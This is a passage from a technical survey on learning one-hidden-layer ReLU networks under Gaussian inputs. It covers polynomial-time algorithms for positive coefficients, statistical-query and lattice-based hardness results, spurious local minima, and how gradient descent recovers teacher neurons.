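What remains is a regression. The learner chooses non-negative numbers α_1 to α_m, with m at most k, to minimise the average of

(y − g·x − ½ Σ α_j |v_j·x|)².

This is a convex quadratic function of the α_j, so it has no bad local minima. The result is a linear function plus at most k absolute values. A single v_j may represent several nearly parallel neurons. The two earlier algorithms have much larger outputs. The 2020 algorithm returns a sum of quasi-polynomially many ReLUs, and the 2024 algorithm returns a high-degree polynomial.

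### Drawing the probes one at a time

To find the rough directions, Zheng's algorithm draws a new real vector z for each index, using what it has learned so far to choose how to draw it. The method above instead fills all the indices with a single vector in each probe, and keeps drawing vectors until one happens to work.

The procedure works as if neuron i had been picked with probability a_i and every z then drawn from a Gaussian reweighted by (w_i·z)². The algorithm doesn't know the w_i, but it can produce vectors with this distribution from the compressed moment alone, up to estimation error. Each z multiplies the odds between two neurons by the ratio of their values of (w·z)². If the two are perpendicular, the logarithm of the odds moves by 2 on average in favour of the picked one, so each draw typically multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and ten draws give odds of several hundred million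 to one. By then, the final two indices hold a d × d matrix close to w_iw_iᵀ or an average over near neighbours of w_i, and the algorithm returns its top eigenvector.

Using separate real vectors also avoids the noise caused by repeating a single one. The components of z_1 ⊗ z_2 along w^⊗2 and along the scaled identity matrix both have mean square 1.

The procedure returns a vector close to neuron i with probability at least a_i/3, if a_i is above a chosen threshold, and it rarely returns a vector that is far from all neurons. Running it many times and keeping the directions that come up often therefore replaces the high-degree test. (An appendix gives an alternative with complex probes, much like the one that Diakonikolas and colleagues use.)

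The refinement step is the same in principle, but Zheng matches the width γ to the current error bound. If the bound is tight, the new weight vector is then about 45° from v. Each round shrinks the error bound by a factor of about 110 instead of 1.5, so the method takes fewer rounds. However, the direction-finding step has to be much more precise, producing rough directions accurate to 0.001.

### Keeping the output positive and small

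Zheng's learner returns a ReLU network with positive coefficients and at most k + min(k, d) neurons. It first fits a network with two neurons for each direction it has found, max(0, v_j·x) and max(0, −v_j·x), with coefficients c_j and c′_j. This network computes

½ Σ (c_j + c′_j)|v_j·x| + ½ Σ (c_j − c′_j) v_j·x.

The second sum depends only on the vector Σ (c_j − c′_j)v_j. If the v_j are linearly dependent, the learner can change the differences c_j − c′_j without changing this vector, and it does so until one neuron of a pair has coefficient zero. It can repeat this until the number of pairs that still have both neurons is at most the dimension of the span of the v_j.

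Suppose the fit gives a coefficient of ½ to all six neurons for the three unit vectors from the first section, which are at 120° to one another. These vectors add up to zero, so raising all three differences from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output. It gives three neurons a coefficient of 1 and removes the other three.

### Labels that no such network produces

Zheng also gives a bound for arbitrary labels with a finite mean square. Let V be the variance of the label noise. Let A be the mean squared difference between the average label at x and the best positive network with k neurons and coefficients adding up to at most 1. The learner returns a positive network with O(k log(2/ε)) neurons and a mean squared error of at most

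V + C k³ log^4.5(2k/ε) A + ε,

where C is an unspecified constant. The noise enters only once, as it must for any predictor, but the bound multiplies the mismatch A by a very large factor.

The factor of k³ arises because a root-mean-square mismatch of √A can hide a neuron whose coefficient is below about √k · √A, ignoring logarithmic factors. Missing k such neurons adds an error of up to k^1.5 √A, which is k³A when squared.

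Refinement also becomes harder, because keeping only a fraction γ of the examples can magnify the mismatch by 1/√γ. The learner can therefore locate neurons with large coefficients more precisely than those with small ones. To compensate, it replaces |w_i·x| with (w_i·x) · sign(v·x), where v is the nearest candidate, oriented to match w_i. The two differ only when w_i·x and v·x have opposite signs, and w_i·x is usually small there. If v is 0.1 radians from w_i, the mean squared error is about 0.0002, compared with up to 0.005 for using v itself as the weight vector. The formula is linear in w_i, so fitting it is still convex. The learner converts the result into a positive ReLU network at the end.

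For ten neurons and ε = 0.01, the factor in front of A is about nine million even if C = 1. A positive network with coefficients adding up to at most 1 has a mean square of at most ½, so the bound improves on always predicting zero only if A is below roughly 5 × 10⁻⁸. The bound shows that the method still works with a tiny mismatch, but it guarantees very little when the labels only roughly match those of a positive network.

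### How large the polynomials are

Neither paper states the exponents of its polynomial bounds or reports experiments. The constants in the proofs suggest that the exponents are enormous. In the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, the test alone uses up to about (k/a_0)^810 examples, where a_0 = √ε/(4k) is the smallest coefficient that matters. For ten neurons and ε = 0.01, this is about 10^2900 examples. Much of the exponent is slack, since the geometry of the pruning step seems to allow τ = 0.3 instead of 1/200, which would reduce the exponent to about 23.

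The probes are a bigger problem, because by a rough calculation from the proof, the guaranteed probability that one probe singles out a given neuron is about (a_0/k) to the power 5 × 10¹⁰. Zheng's proof doesn't depend on a probe happening to single out a neuron, but with its stated constants it uses moments of degree above 10¹³. Neither proof is designed to keep these numbers small, and Zheng lists smaller exponents as a goal for later work. Still, for any network of practical size, the older bounds that are exponential in k are smaller than the new ones with their current constants.

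Both theorems need standard Gaussian inputs, for the Hermite moments and for the step that selects and stretches examples. They also exclude biases inside the neurons. With a bias b, a ReLU's contribution to the degree-4 moment is b² − 1 times a positive number, so it changes sign when b passes 1 or −1. A network with positive output coefficients can then have moments of mixed sign, and its neurons' contributions can cancel, just as they do when the output coefficients have mixed signs. The algorithms give no guarantee for that case, and known lower bounds rule out a direct extension.

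## Proofs that some one-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn

For networks whose output coefficients have mixed signs, the best algorithm in the literature still takes (dk/ε)^O(k) time. To show that nothing much faster exists, somebody would have to prove a lower bound on the running time of every possible algorithm. Nobody knows how to do this, because such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. (If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a small network that fits the examples.)

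Researchers therefore prove weaker results. Some prove that no algorithm of a certain type can succeed. Others allow any algorithm but prove a conditional lower bound, which shows that anyone who could learn these networks quickly could also quickly solve another problem that experts believe to be intractable. Such a bound establishes that the networks are hard to learn only if that belief is correct.

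### Learning from correlations alone

A correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithm queries correlations with the labels instead of seeing individual labels. For each query, it chooses a function q of the input, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of E[y q(x)]. It can make many queries, and each can depend on earlier answers.

Suppose the teacher is a single ReLU with unit weight vector w, and q(x) is the sign of the first input. Then E[y q(x)] is w_1/√(2π), or about 0.4w_1. With τ = 0.01, the answer gives w_1 to within 0.025, and d such queries, one per input, estimate the whole vector. On real data the learner would estimate each correlation by averaging over examples. This generally takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, as Diakonikolas and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on multi-index models, or about 10,000 here.

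Gradient descent on the squared loss fits this model. If h(x) is the student's output and ∇ means the derivative with respect to the student's weights, then

∇E[(h(x) − y)²] = 2E[h(x)∇h(x)] − 2E[y∇h(x)].

The first term doesn't contain the labels, so the learner can compute it from the input distribution. Each entry of the second term is a correlational query, up to scaling. Gradient descent tolerates small errors in the gradient, so a CSQ algorithm can simulate it, whatever the student's architecture. The same argument applies to cross-entropy, because the label enters its gradient only as a multiplier. A CSQ algorithm can also estimate moment tensors and the designed loss G, because they are averages of the label times a polynomial.

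### Networks that almost every query misses

Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, construct a family of networks that are very hard to detect by correlation. The simplest ReLU example has four neurons and depends on two inputs:

f(x) = |x_1 + x_2|/√2 − |x_1 − x_2|/√2.

This equals √2 times the smaller of |x_1| and |x_2|, with a plus sign if x_1 and x_2 have the same sign and a minus sign if they don't. Changing the sign of either input therefore changes the sign of f. The same network applied to x_1 and x_3 doesn't depend on x_2, so its product with f changes sign when x_2 does and averages to zero. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and the resulting networks are all uncorrelated with one another.

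The general construction picks m inputs and uses k = 2^m neurons, one for each pattern of m plus and minus signs. The pattern gives the direction of the weight vector, and the product of its signs gives the output coefficient. The output changes sign whenever any one of the m inputs does, so every moment below degree m is zero. (Goel and colleagues state the result for every m, but with ReLUs the neurons cancel completely if m is odd and above 1. With sigmoids they cancel if m is even. The bound survives, since m can always have the right parity.)

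If we scale these networks to have mean square 1, Bessel's inequality implies that the squares of a query's correlations with them add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² networks can have a correlation above τ with any one query, which is how Zhao explains the bound. For the others, zero is an acceptable answer. A learner that receives only zeros therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates per query.

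With 1,024 neurons, m is 10, and 100 inputs give about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates. Answering a query to within 0.001 takes about a million examples and eliminates at most a million candidates, so the learner needs about 17 million queries. With 1,000 inputs it needs 2.6 × 10¹⁷. In general, the work required grows like d^Ω(log k), where the exponent is at least a constant times log k, and this is faster than any polynomial in d and k.

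In the same year, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a stronger bound using the alternating network from the section on subspace search, whose k weight vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. They place the circle in a random plane. Two random planes in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of roughly 1/√d. Because all moments below degree k/2 vanish, the correlation between two such networks is at most about this overlap raised to the power k/2, which is d^(−k/4). There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular planes, so a CSQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance so small that achieving it takes d^Ω(k) examples.

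The constants in the proof allow an exponent close to k/4. For twenty neurons the bound is then about d⁵, and doubling d multiplies it by up to 32. The (dk/ε)^O(k) algorithm of Diakonikolas and Kane uses only moments and least-squares regression, so it is a CSQ algorithm, and its exponent is the best possible for that class up to a constant factor.

The bound applies only if the learner's error must be small compared with the network's output. If the absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1, the alternating network's root mean square output is about 2.5/k², or 0.006 for twenty neurons, so a learner allowed a larger error than that could succeed by always predicting zero.

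Both families depend on neurons cancelling one another, which positive coefficients prevent. The 2020 algorithm for positive coefficients is a CSQ algorithm, and Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that their fully polynomial algorithm of October 2026 can also be a CSQ algorithm. Mixed signs are therefore provably harder than positive ones for CSQ algorithms. Extending the 2026 algorithm to mixed signs would require using the labels in a way that CSQ algorithms don't.

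### What the squared labels reveal

An algorithm outside the CSQ model can square the labels, and for the alternating network this is enough to find the plane. If the network has mean square 1, then

E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] = P,

where P is the matrix that projects onto the hidden plane. This holds for any number of neurons. It works for the same reason as the 2025 multi-index algorithm: large labels tend to occur when x has a large component in the plane. The learner can estimate this matrix from polynomially many examples, find the plane, and then look for the network in two dimensions. Chen and colleagues mention an even earlier algorithm, with a running time polynomial in d, that also falls outside the CSQ model.

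So the CSQ bounds are fairly weak evidence that mixed signs are hard for every algorithm. Squaring the labels doesn't solve the general problem, though. For any bias-free ReLU network that isn't zero everywhere, the matrix has at least one positive eigenvalue in the subspace of the weight vectors, so it always reveals some direction. But other neurons may have almost no effect on the matrix.

This workaround fails when every label is 1 or −1, because y² is then always 1. Any function of x and y can then be written as A(x) + yB(x), so every query reduces to a correlation. Goel and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound for all statistical query algorithms, meaning those that can ask for the approximate average of any function of x and y. In their classification problem, the average label at x is an odd function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, of a mixed-sign network's output. The bound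 covers gradient descent with noisy gradients on any loss computable in polynomial time. It doesn't conflict with the cross-entropy guarantee of Fu and colleagues, whose networks have positive output coefficients and linearly independent weight vectors.

The lower bounds don't cover ordinary SGD because it processes examples one at a time. Goel and colleagues cite Abbe and Sandon's result that SGD on a specially designed network can simulate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. An unconditional lower bound for SGD would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

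Goel and colleagues also ran small experiments. In one, the teacher had 14 inputs and 256 ReLUs, and the student had five times as many neurons. Gradient descent on 6,000 examples brought the training error close to zero, but the test error stayed high. The student had 20,481 parameters, so ordinary overfitting may partly explain this. A learner that knew the teacher's form could have found it by checking only 3,003 sets of 8 inputs.

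### A zigzag that no fast algorithm can find

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that, under their hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can do even slightly better than always predicting the average label. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the networks have biases and mixed signs, and k grows faster than √(d log d). The labels contain Gaussian noise, which can be as small as one over any fixed polynomial in d.

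The assumption concerns lattices. A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors, like the crossing points of a slanted grid. The given vectors can be long even if the lattice contains short ones. For example, (101, 100) and (100, 99) generate every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates, so the shortest non-zero vector has length 1. Short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions but very difficult to find in hundreds of dimensions.

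GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether a lattice's shortest non-zero vector is shorter than some length t or at least α times that length. Li and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve it when α is a polynomial in the dimension. The best polynomial-time method they cite, from 1982, needs α to be exponential. Some modern cryptography depends on lattice problems of this kind.

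For a Gaussian input x, let y be the fractional part of γw·x + e, where w is a hidden unit vector, γ is at least 2√d and e is a little noise. An earlier result shows that if GapSVP is hard, no fast algorithm can distinguish these values of y from uniformly random numbers.

Li and colleagues turn each number into a label by applying a zigzag function with period 1, slope 1 or −1, and values between −¼ and ¼. Because the function has period 1, dropping the whole-number part of its argument doesn't change its value, so the label is the zigzag of γw·x, apart from the noise. This noise is inside the zigzag, so its effect on the label depends on the input. They therefore add slightly larger Gaussian noise to the label, which makes the result almost indistinguishable from the zigzag of γw·x plus Gaussian noise.

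A ReLU network can match the zigzag exactly over any finite range, since each neuron adds one kink. Covering the range from −R to R takes 4R + 2 neurons. In 100 dimensions with γ = 20, R = 100 covers five standard deviations, so 402 neurons are enough. A learner that predicted these labels better than a constant could be used to detect that the original numbers weren't random, which would give a fast quantum algorithm for GapSVP.

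The zigzag gives a learner almost no signal to guide it towards w. In this example, a zigzag in a direction 3° from w has a correlation of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the labels, and at 1° the correlation is still only about 0.09.

The construction needs both biases and coefficients of mixed sign. If all the coefficients are positive, the output is a convex function of x, which can't zigzag. Without biases, every neuron along a single direction has its kink at zero.

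The amount of noise also matters. Li and colleagues show that learning stays hard when the noise has a much smaller standard deviation, 2^(−d^η) for any fixed η between 0 and ½, if GapSVP is hard for correspondingly larger values of α. They leave open the case of exponentially small noise. At that noise level, a lattice algorithm can learn a single neuron with a cosine activation, which is also a hidden wave, so the zigzag might be easy to learn from exact labels.

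With two hidden layers, learning can be hard even without label noise. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves both a general statistical query bound and a cryptographic bound for Gaussian inputs and exact labels. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (November 2026) derives hardness for two hidden layers from worst-case lattice problems, with exact labels and inputs drawn uniformly from a finite grid.

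### Whether natural weights avoid the problem

In all the hard networks above, the k weight vectors lie in unusually few dimensions: a plane for the alternating network, a space of log₂ k dimensions for the construction of Goel and colleagues, and a line for the zigzag. Random weight vectors don't lie close to such a low-dimensional space if k is well below d. With 100 inputs, κ is about 2 for ten random neurons and about 6 for fifty. For Gaussian inputs and linearly independent weight vectors, the tensor algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues runs in time polynomial in κ and the other parameters, and it allows mixed signs and biases.

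Natural weights help much less if the inputs can be arbitrary. Daniely and Vardi showed that networks with random hidden weights are hard to learn in that setting, even when the output coefficients are all 1 and the network clips its output to between 0 and 1. Their result covers normal, uniform and plus-or-minus-one weights, as well as random convolutional networks.

Their assumption is about random K-SAT formulas. A formula is a list of constraints on n true-or-false variables, and each constraint requires at least one of K chosen variables to have a specified value. A random formula with many more than n constraints almost certainly has no solution. Daniely and Vardi assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish random formulas from ones with a solution, even when the number of constraints is a large power of n, as long as K is large enough. The best algorithms they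 cite need about n^(K/2) constraints to do this, which is n⁵ for K = 10.

Daniely and colleagues show that one-hidden-layer networks are still hard to learn when the inputs are independent random bits with Gaussian noise added, and all the weights have Gaussian noise added too. In their networks, the output neuron also applies a ReLU. The result assumes that some functions can stretch a short random string into a longer one that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a random one, even though each bit of the longer string depends on only a fixed number of bits of the short one.

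With Gaussian inputs, networks with random weights can be hard to learn when they have many more neurons than inputs. Mondelli and Montanari (2018), in *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layers Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, study networks with random weight vectors, output coefficients of 1 and polynomial activations. Their simplest case has d inputs, k neurons and an activation of degree 3, such as z³ − 3z, with k well above d^1.5 and well below d². For 100 inputs, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. Assuming that no fast algorithm can decompose random third-order tensors with substantially more components than current methods can handle, they conclude that no polynomial-time learner can do better than predicting the average label.

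This hardness result can hold only for learners that must return a network of the same form, because the teacher is a cubic polynomial. In 100 variables it has 176,851 coefficients, which ordinary least squares can fit in polynomial time. The result therefore concerns finding the weights, and prediction remains easy. The result also depends on the activation. A polynomial of degree 3 has no moments above order 3, but a ReLU has non-zero moments of every even order, so learners can use higher-order tensors, which can separate more neurons.

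### The easy, hard and open cases

In the table, "easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and inputs are Gaussian unless otherwise noted. All the cases concern prediction with one-hidden-layer networks.

| Networks | Status | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Positive coefficients, no biases, any weight vectors | Easy | Diakonikolas and colleagues; Zheng |
| Mixed signs, biases allowed, well-conditioned weight vectors | Easy | Awasthi and colleagues |
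| Mixed signs, no biases, fixed k | Easy, but the exponent grows with k | Diakonikolas and Kane |
| Mixed signs, no biases, exact labels, growing k | Hard for CSQ algorithms, otherwise open | Diakonikolas and colleagues; Goel and colleagues |
| Mixed signs, biases, small Gaussian noise, k above about √(d log d) | Hard | GapSVP |
| Mixed signs, biases, exact labels, growing k | Hard for CSQ algorithms, otherwise open | The same CSQ bounds |
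| Random hidden weights, arbitrary inputs, clipped output | Hard | Random K-SAT |

No result since October 2026 seems to have settled the case of mixed signs without biases. The existing lower-bound methods don't transfer easily to this case. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues cite a theorem of Vempala and Wilmes that general statistical query bounds can't apply to any real-valued family that meets a simple non-degeneracy condition. The lattice construction needs biases and label noise. A fully polynomial algorithm would have to use more than correlations with the labels and detect neurons that are barely detectable from the squared labels.

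## What gradient descent does on the same problem

Gradient descent on the squared loss is a CSQ algorithm, so the lower bounds in the last section apply to it. These bounds don't rule out learning networks with perpendicular weight vectors and positive output coefficients, which the provable methods learn in polynomial time. But gradient descent failed on such a network in Ge and colleagues' 50-neuron test, though they couldn't prove that their runs had ended in spurious local minima. Safran and Shamir proved that such minima exist for teacher networks with 6 to 20 neurons in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017).

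### Spurious minima when the student is no wider than the teacher

In their set-up, the teacher has k ReLUs without biases, perpendicular unit weight vectors and output coefficients of 1. The student has the same form, and its output coefficients stay fixed at 1. With Gaussian inputs, the average of σ(u·x)σ(v·x) is

‖u‖‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π),

where θ is the angle between u and v. The population loss is a sum of such terms, so Safran and Shamir could run gradient descent on the exact loss, with no sampling error. They used 1,000 random starts for each network size and stopped a run when its gradient was almost zero.

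An almost-zero gradient doesn't prove that a local minimum is nearby. Safran and Shamir therefore used guaranteed-precision arithmetic to check that the loss at the endpoint was well above zero and curved upwards in every direction. They also bounded how fast this curvature can change. These facts imply that the loss everywhere on some small sphere around the endpoint is higher than at the endpoint, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. For six neurons, the sphere's radius is about 10⁻⁷.

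The table shows how often a run ended at a proven spurious minimum.

| Teacher neurons | Student of the same width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested | not tested |

Adding one neuron to the student nearly removes the problem when the teacher has ten neurons, but not when it has eighteen. The experiments used at most 20 student neurons, so two extra neurons may also stop being enough for larger teachers. The proof also covers inputs with more than k dimensions. In high dimension, it covers nearly all teachers with random weight vectors, because such vectors are almost perpendicular.

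At the minimum for k = 6, five student neurons lie close to five different teacher neurons, but each also leans towards the remaining teacher neuron, w_1, with a component of 0.31. The sixth student neuron points about 140° away from w_1. The split max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2 suggests why this configuration is stable. The absolute value is the same for w_1 and −w_1, so a neuron pointing roughly opposite to w_1 supplies much of the even part of w_1's output. Its linear part is wrong, but the other five compensate by leaning towards w_1, and the student's weight vectors have a total component of 0.94 along w_1, close to the correct value of 1. This fits the finding of Ge and colleagues that training succeeded with the activation |z|/2, which has no linear part.

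These minima hurt parameter recovery much more than prediction. With six neurons, the loss (half the mean squared error) at the spurious minimum is 0.025, compared with 0.27 for the best linear fit and 1.02 for always predicting the average label. The trapped student therefore explains about 98% of the variance of the labels, or about 99% with 20 neurons.

SGD can still get stuck despite its randomness. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) shows that the local minima of this loss correspond to points that attract SGD, even when it uses a new example at every step.

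### Which teachers are hard to match

In Safran and Shamir's experiments, the student starts with the correct output coefficients. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, trained both layers and the biases, using 10,000 Gaussian inputs and 50 random starts for each teacher. They compared three kinds of teacher. In the first, the weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, and half the output coefficients are 1 and half are −1. In the second, all the weight vectors lie within 22.5° of a common direction and every coefficient is 1. The third has random weight vectors and no biases.

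The table shows the share of completed runs in which the student matched the teacher, for two-input ReLU networks with student and teacher of the same width.

| Teacher neurons | Different directions, mixed signs | Random weights | Similar directions, same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 50% | 27% | 8% |

Only about a fifth of the runs with 16 neurons finished, so those rates are unreliable. Four-neuron teachers were easier to match with eight inputs than with two, at 82%, 79% and 63%.

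Mixed signs come out ahead here, although positive coefficients make the moment methods much easier. But the outer columns differ in both signs and directions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sign. When Sandbrink and colleagues changed only the signs, neither new kind of teacher gave much better results than the hardest one. The runs failed in different ways, though. With same-sign teachers, many student neurons moved their kinks beyond all the data, where a ReLU is either off or linear across the whole dataset. With mixed signs, more runs ended in minima where every neuron's kink was still within the data.

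Wrong output signs explain part of this. In tests with a single neuron, no student that started with the wrong sign ever matched the teacher. A short calculation shows why. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the quantity

a² − ‖w‖² − b²

stays constant for each ReLU, where a is its output coefficient, w its weight vector and b its bias. These students started with a = −0.1, ‖w‖ = 0.1 and b = 0, so the quantity was zero. The coefficient a could therefore reach zero only if the whole neuron vanished, and it could never become positive. If a learns ten times faster than w and b, the constant becomes a²/10 − ‖w‖² − b². It now starts at −0.009, which allows a to pass through zero while the neuron still has some length. Sandbrink and colleagues did find that faster learning of the output coefficients and slower learning of the biases raised success rates. Switching to Adam, a popular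 variant of gradient descent, did not.

### Two neurons: a long pause but no trap

The loss landscape is benign with only two neurons, correct output signs and no biases. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study two teacher neurons with coefficients of 1 and an angle of at most 90° between them. They prove that every point with zero gradient and two non-zero student vectors is either the teacher or a saddle with a downhill direction. Gradient descent on the population loss with infinitely small steps converges to the teacher from almost every starting point.

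Starting from small weights, gradient descent first turns both student neurons towards the bisector, the direction halfway between the two teacher neurons. If the teacher neurons are perpendicular, both students approach a saddle on the bisector where each has length 0.76. The loss there is 0.089, only slightly below the 0.091 of the best linear fit. The students then separate. Near the saddle, the distance between them grows by a factor of e every 1.7 units of training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size).

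A higher input dimension d makes the initial difference between the students smaller relative to their length, so they take longer to separate. The extra time is only ½ log d, with probability bounded away from zero over random Gaussian starts of a fixed, sufficiently small scale. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 adds about 2.3 units of time, or 23 steps with a step size of 0.1. Simulations by Li and colleagues agree with this rate. The theorems assume exact gradients, so they don't establish how many examples are needed.

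The pause comes from the Hermite degrees of the teacher. The degree-1 moment is proportional to w_1 + w_2, which points along the bisector, and the difference w_1 − w_2 first appears at degree 2. For three or more perpendicular neurons with equal coefficients, rotating all the weight vectors together around their average leaves the degree-1 and degree-2 moments unchanged, so only degree 4 and above can identify the individual neurons.

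### How long the search takes

Suppose the teacher is a single neuron σ(w·x), the student is σ(v·x) with a unit vector v, and u = w·v is their overlap. By the Hermite identity, the correlation between the two outputs is Σ c_m² u^m, where c_m is the m-th Hermite coefficient of σ. A random start in d dimensions gives an overlap of only about 1/√d, so among the terms that depend on u, the lowest-degree one with a non-zero coefficient dominates. Its degree, s, is called the information exponent. Gradient descent increases u at a rate proportional to u^(s−1), so a larger s means a longer wait before visible progress.

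| Information exponent s | Example | How u grows at first | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | At a constant rate | Independent of d |
| 2 | Absolute value | Exponentially | About log d |
| 4 | h_4 | At a rate proportional to u³ | About d |
| 6 | h_6 | At a rate proportional to u⁵ | About d² |

For s above 2, the search time is about d^(s/2−1). While u is small, the gradient from one example is mostly noise, so SGD needs a step size of about d^(−s/2) for the noise to average out. Dividing the search time by this step size gives about d^(s−1) steps, which is also the number of examples needed when SGD uses a fresh one at every step. In 100 dimensions, this is 10⁶ for s = 4 and 10¹⁰ for s = 6, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rate is a known one, and *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) matches it for teachers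 with many neurons.

A sum of ReLUs has an information exponent of 1 unless Σ a_i w_i is zero, so gradient descent quickly finds the average direction, as in the two-neuron case. But the exponent doesn't measure how long gradient descent takes to separate the neurons.

### Why spare neurons help

Safran and Shamir's student network has one neuron for each teacher neuron. In a crude model, each of ten student neurons moves to whichever of ten teacher directions is closest to its starting point. The student neurons would then cover all ten directions in only about one run in 2,800. Covering them all would take about 29 student neurons on average.

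Very few of the spare neurons start close to a teacher neuron in the ordinary sense. In 100 dimensions, a random vector lies within 60° of a given direction or its opposite with a probability of about one in ten million. A small head start is enough, though. Ren and colleagues use a student in which each neuron's output coefficient is the squared length of its vector. If the information exponent s is above 2 and the student's output is still tiny, a student neuron whose initial overlap with w_i is u_0 lines up with w_i after a time of about

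1 / (s(s − 2) c_s² a_i u_0^(s−2)).

For s = 4, a neuron with twice the overlap takes a quarter of the time to line up. Its length hardly changes during the search, because the length grows at a rate proportional to u^s, which is only 0.0001 when u = 0.1. Once the neuron has lined up, its squared length grows exponentially until it reaches a_i. The squared loss then no longer pulls other student neurons towards w_i, since the error there is gone. The slower neurons are still small and can line up with another teacher neuron or stay unused. NN-LIFT does something similar when it subtracts each rank-one term before searching for the next.

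This mechanism doesn't guarantee success. Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which students rarely matched certain hard teachers despite being twice as wide. Extra neurons can also slow the last stage of training. Over-parameterisation "exponentially slows down" gradient descent for a single-neuron teacher, according to the title of a 2023 paper by Xu and Du that Li and colleagues cite.

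### Doing better than fixed features

In lazy training, a very wide student's weights stay close to their random initial values, as in the deep ReLU result mentioned earlier. The student then behaves like a kernel method, which fits a weighted combination of fixed functions, so it cannot find the teacher's directions.

Li, Ma and Zhang showed in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* that gradient descent can do better than this. Their teacher is Σ a_i|w_i·x| with d perpendicular weight vectors, which amounts to 2d ReLUs. The coefficients are positive, add up to 1, and lie within a constant factor of 1/d. The student has polynomially many ReLUs, starts from random weights and minimises the ordinary squared loss on polynomially many examples. The algorithm is gradient descent, except that it stops updating any neuron that grows past a certain length.

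With high probability, the student's mean squared error is at most of order 1/d^(1+Q), where Q is a small constant below 1/100. Li, Ma and Zhang also prove that any kernel method using polynomially many examples has an error of at least order 1/d on some teacher of this kind.

Suppose that every coefficient is 1/d. Always predicting the average label then gives an error of 0.36/d, and the best quadratic function gives 0.045/d. A kernel method can therefore improve on the constant prediction by at most a constant factor, whereas gradient descent improves on it by a factor that grows with d. But the proven growth is extremely slow. Even with Q = 0.01, the factor d^Q is only 1.05 for d = 100, and it reaches 2 when d is about 10³⁰. The theorem separates the two methods in principle, but we can conclude little from it about networks of practical size.

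The proof relies heavily on the symmetry of the teacher. In the limit of infinitely many student neurons, the distribution of their weights starts out symmetric and stays that way, so the degree-1 part of the loss is always zero. A student therefore can't get stuck in the way the six-neuron example suggests, with some neurons pointing backward and others having to correct their linear parts. The student fits degrees 0 and 2 first, then goes through a long plateau before fitting the higher degrees.

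### The same question for tensors

The squared loss combines tensor-fitting problems of every degree, so fitting a single tensor is a natural test case. In *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues ask how many components gradient descent needs to fit an order-m tensor that is a sum of k rank-one terms in d dimensions.

Lazy training, in which each component moves only slightly from its starting point, needs about d^(m−1) components even for k = 1. These small changes span at most d dimensions per component, so N components cover at most Nd dimensions of the space of symmetric tensors. For order 4 and d = 100, that space has about 4.4 million dimensions, so covering it takes about 44,000 components.

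If the components can move freely, a modified gradient descent needs only about k^(2.5m) log d of them, multiplied by a power of 1/ε. The dependence on d is only logarithmic because components that start small grow mainly within the subspace spanned by the target's vectors. These vectors don't have to be linearly independent. For order 4, the bound grows as k¹⁰, compared with d³ for lazy training, so it is smaller only when k is below about d^0.3, even before counting the factors for accuracy. This limit is about 4 for d = 100 and 16 for d = 10,000.

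Wang and colleagues had to change the algorithm in two main ways. If a component is u^⊗4 and u has length 0.01, the component has size 10⁻⁸ and gradient descent hardly moves it. They therefore rescale each component so that its size is proportional to the square of the length of u, as in the student network of Ren and colleagues. Because spurious minima exist even with spare components, the algorithm also regularly restarts the smallest component from a new random position, so that it may fit what the others have not.

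### Many neurons, learned one after another

Ren and colleagues need neither restarts nor a length limit. They prove that plain SGD on the squared loss, with a new example at every step, recovers all k neurons of a teacher with perpendicular weight vectors and positive output coefficients. The student needs only about k log k neurons. If the squares of the coefficients add up to 1 and the smallest coefficient is a_min, the number of examples is about

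d^(s−1) · poly(k) / a_min².

Earlier bounds for ordinary gradient training grew exponentially with the ratio of the largest coefficient to the smallest. Some earlier analyses covered methods that first trained the hidden layer only on its correlation with the labels, so strong teacher neurons kept attracting student neurons that were needed to match the weak ones. With the full squared loss, a strong teacher neuron stops attracting students once one of them has matched it.

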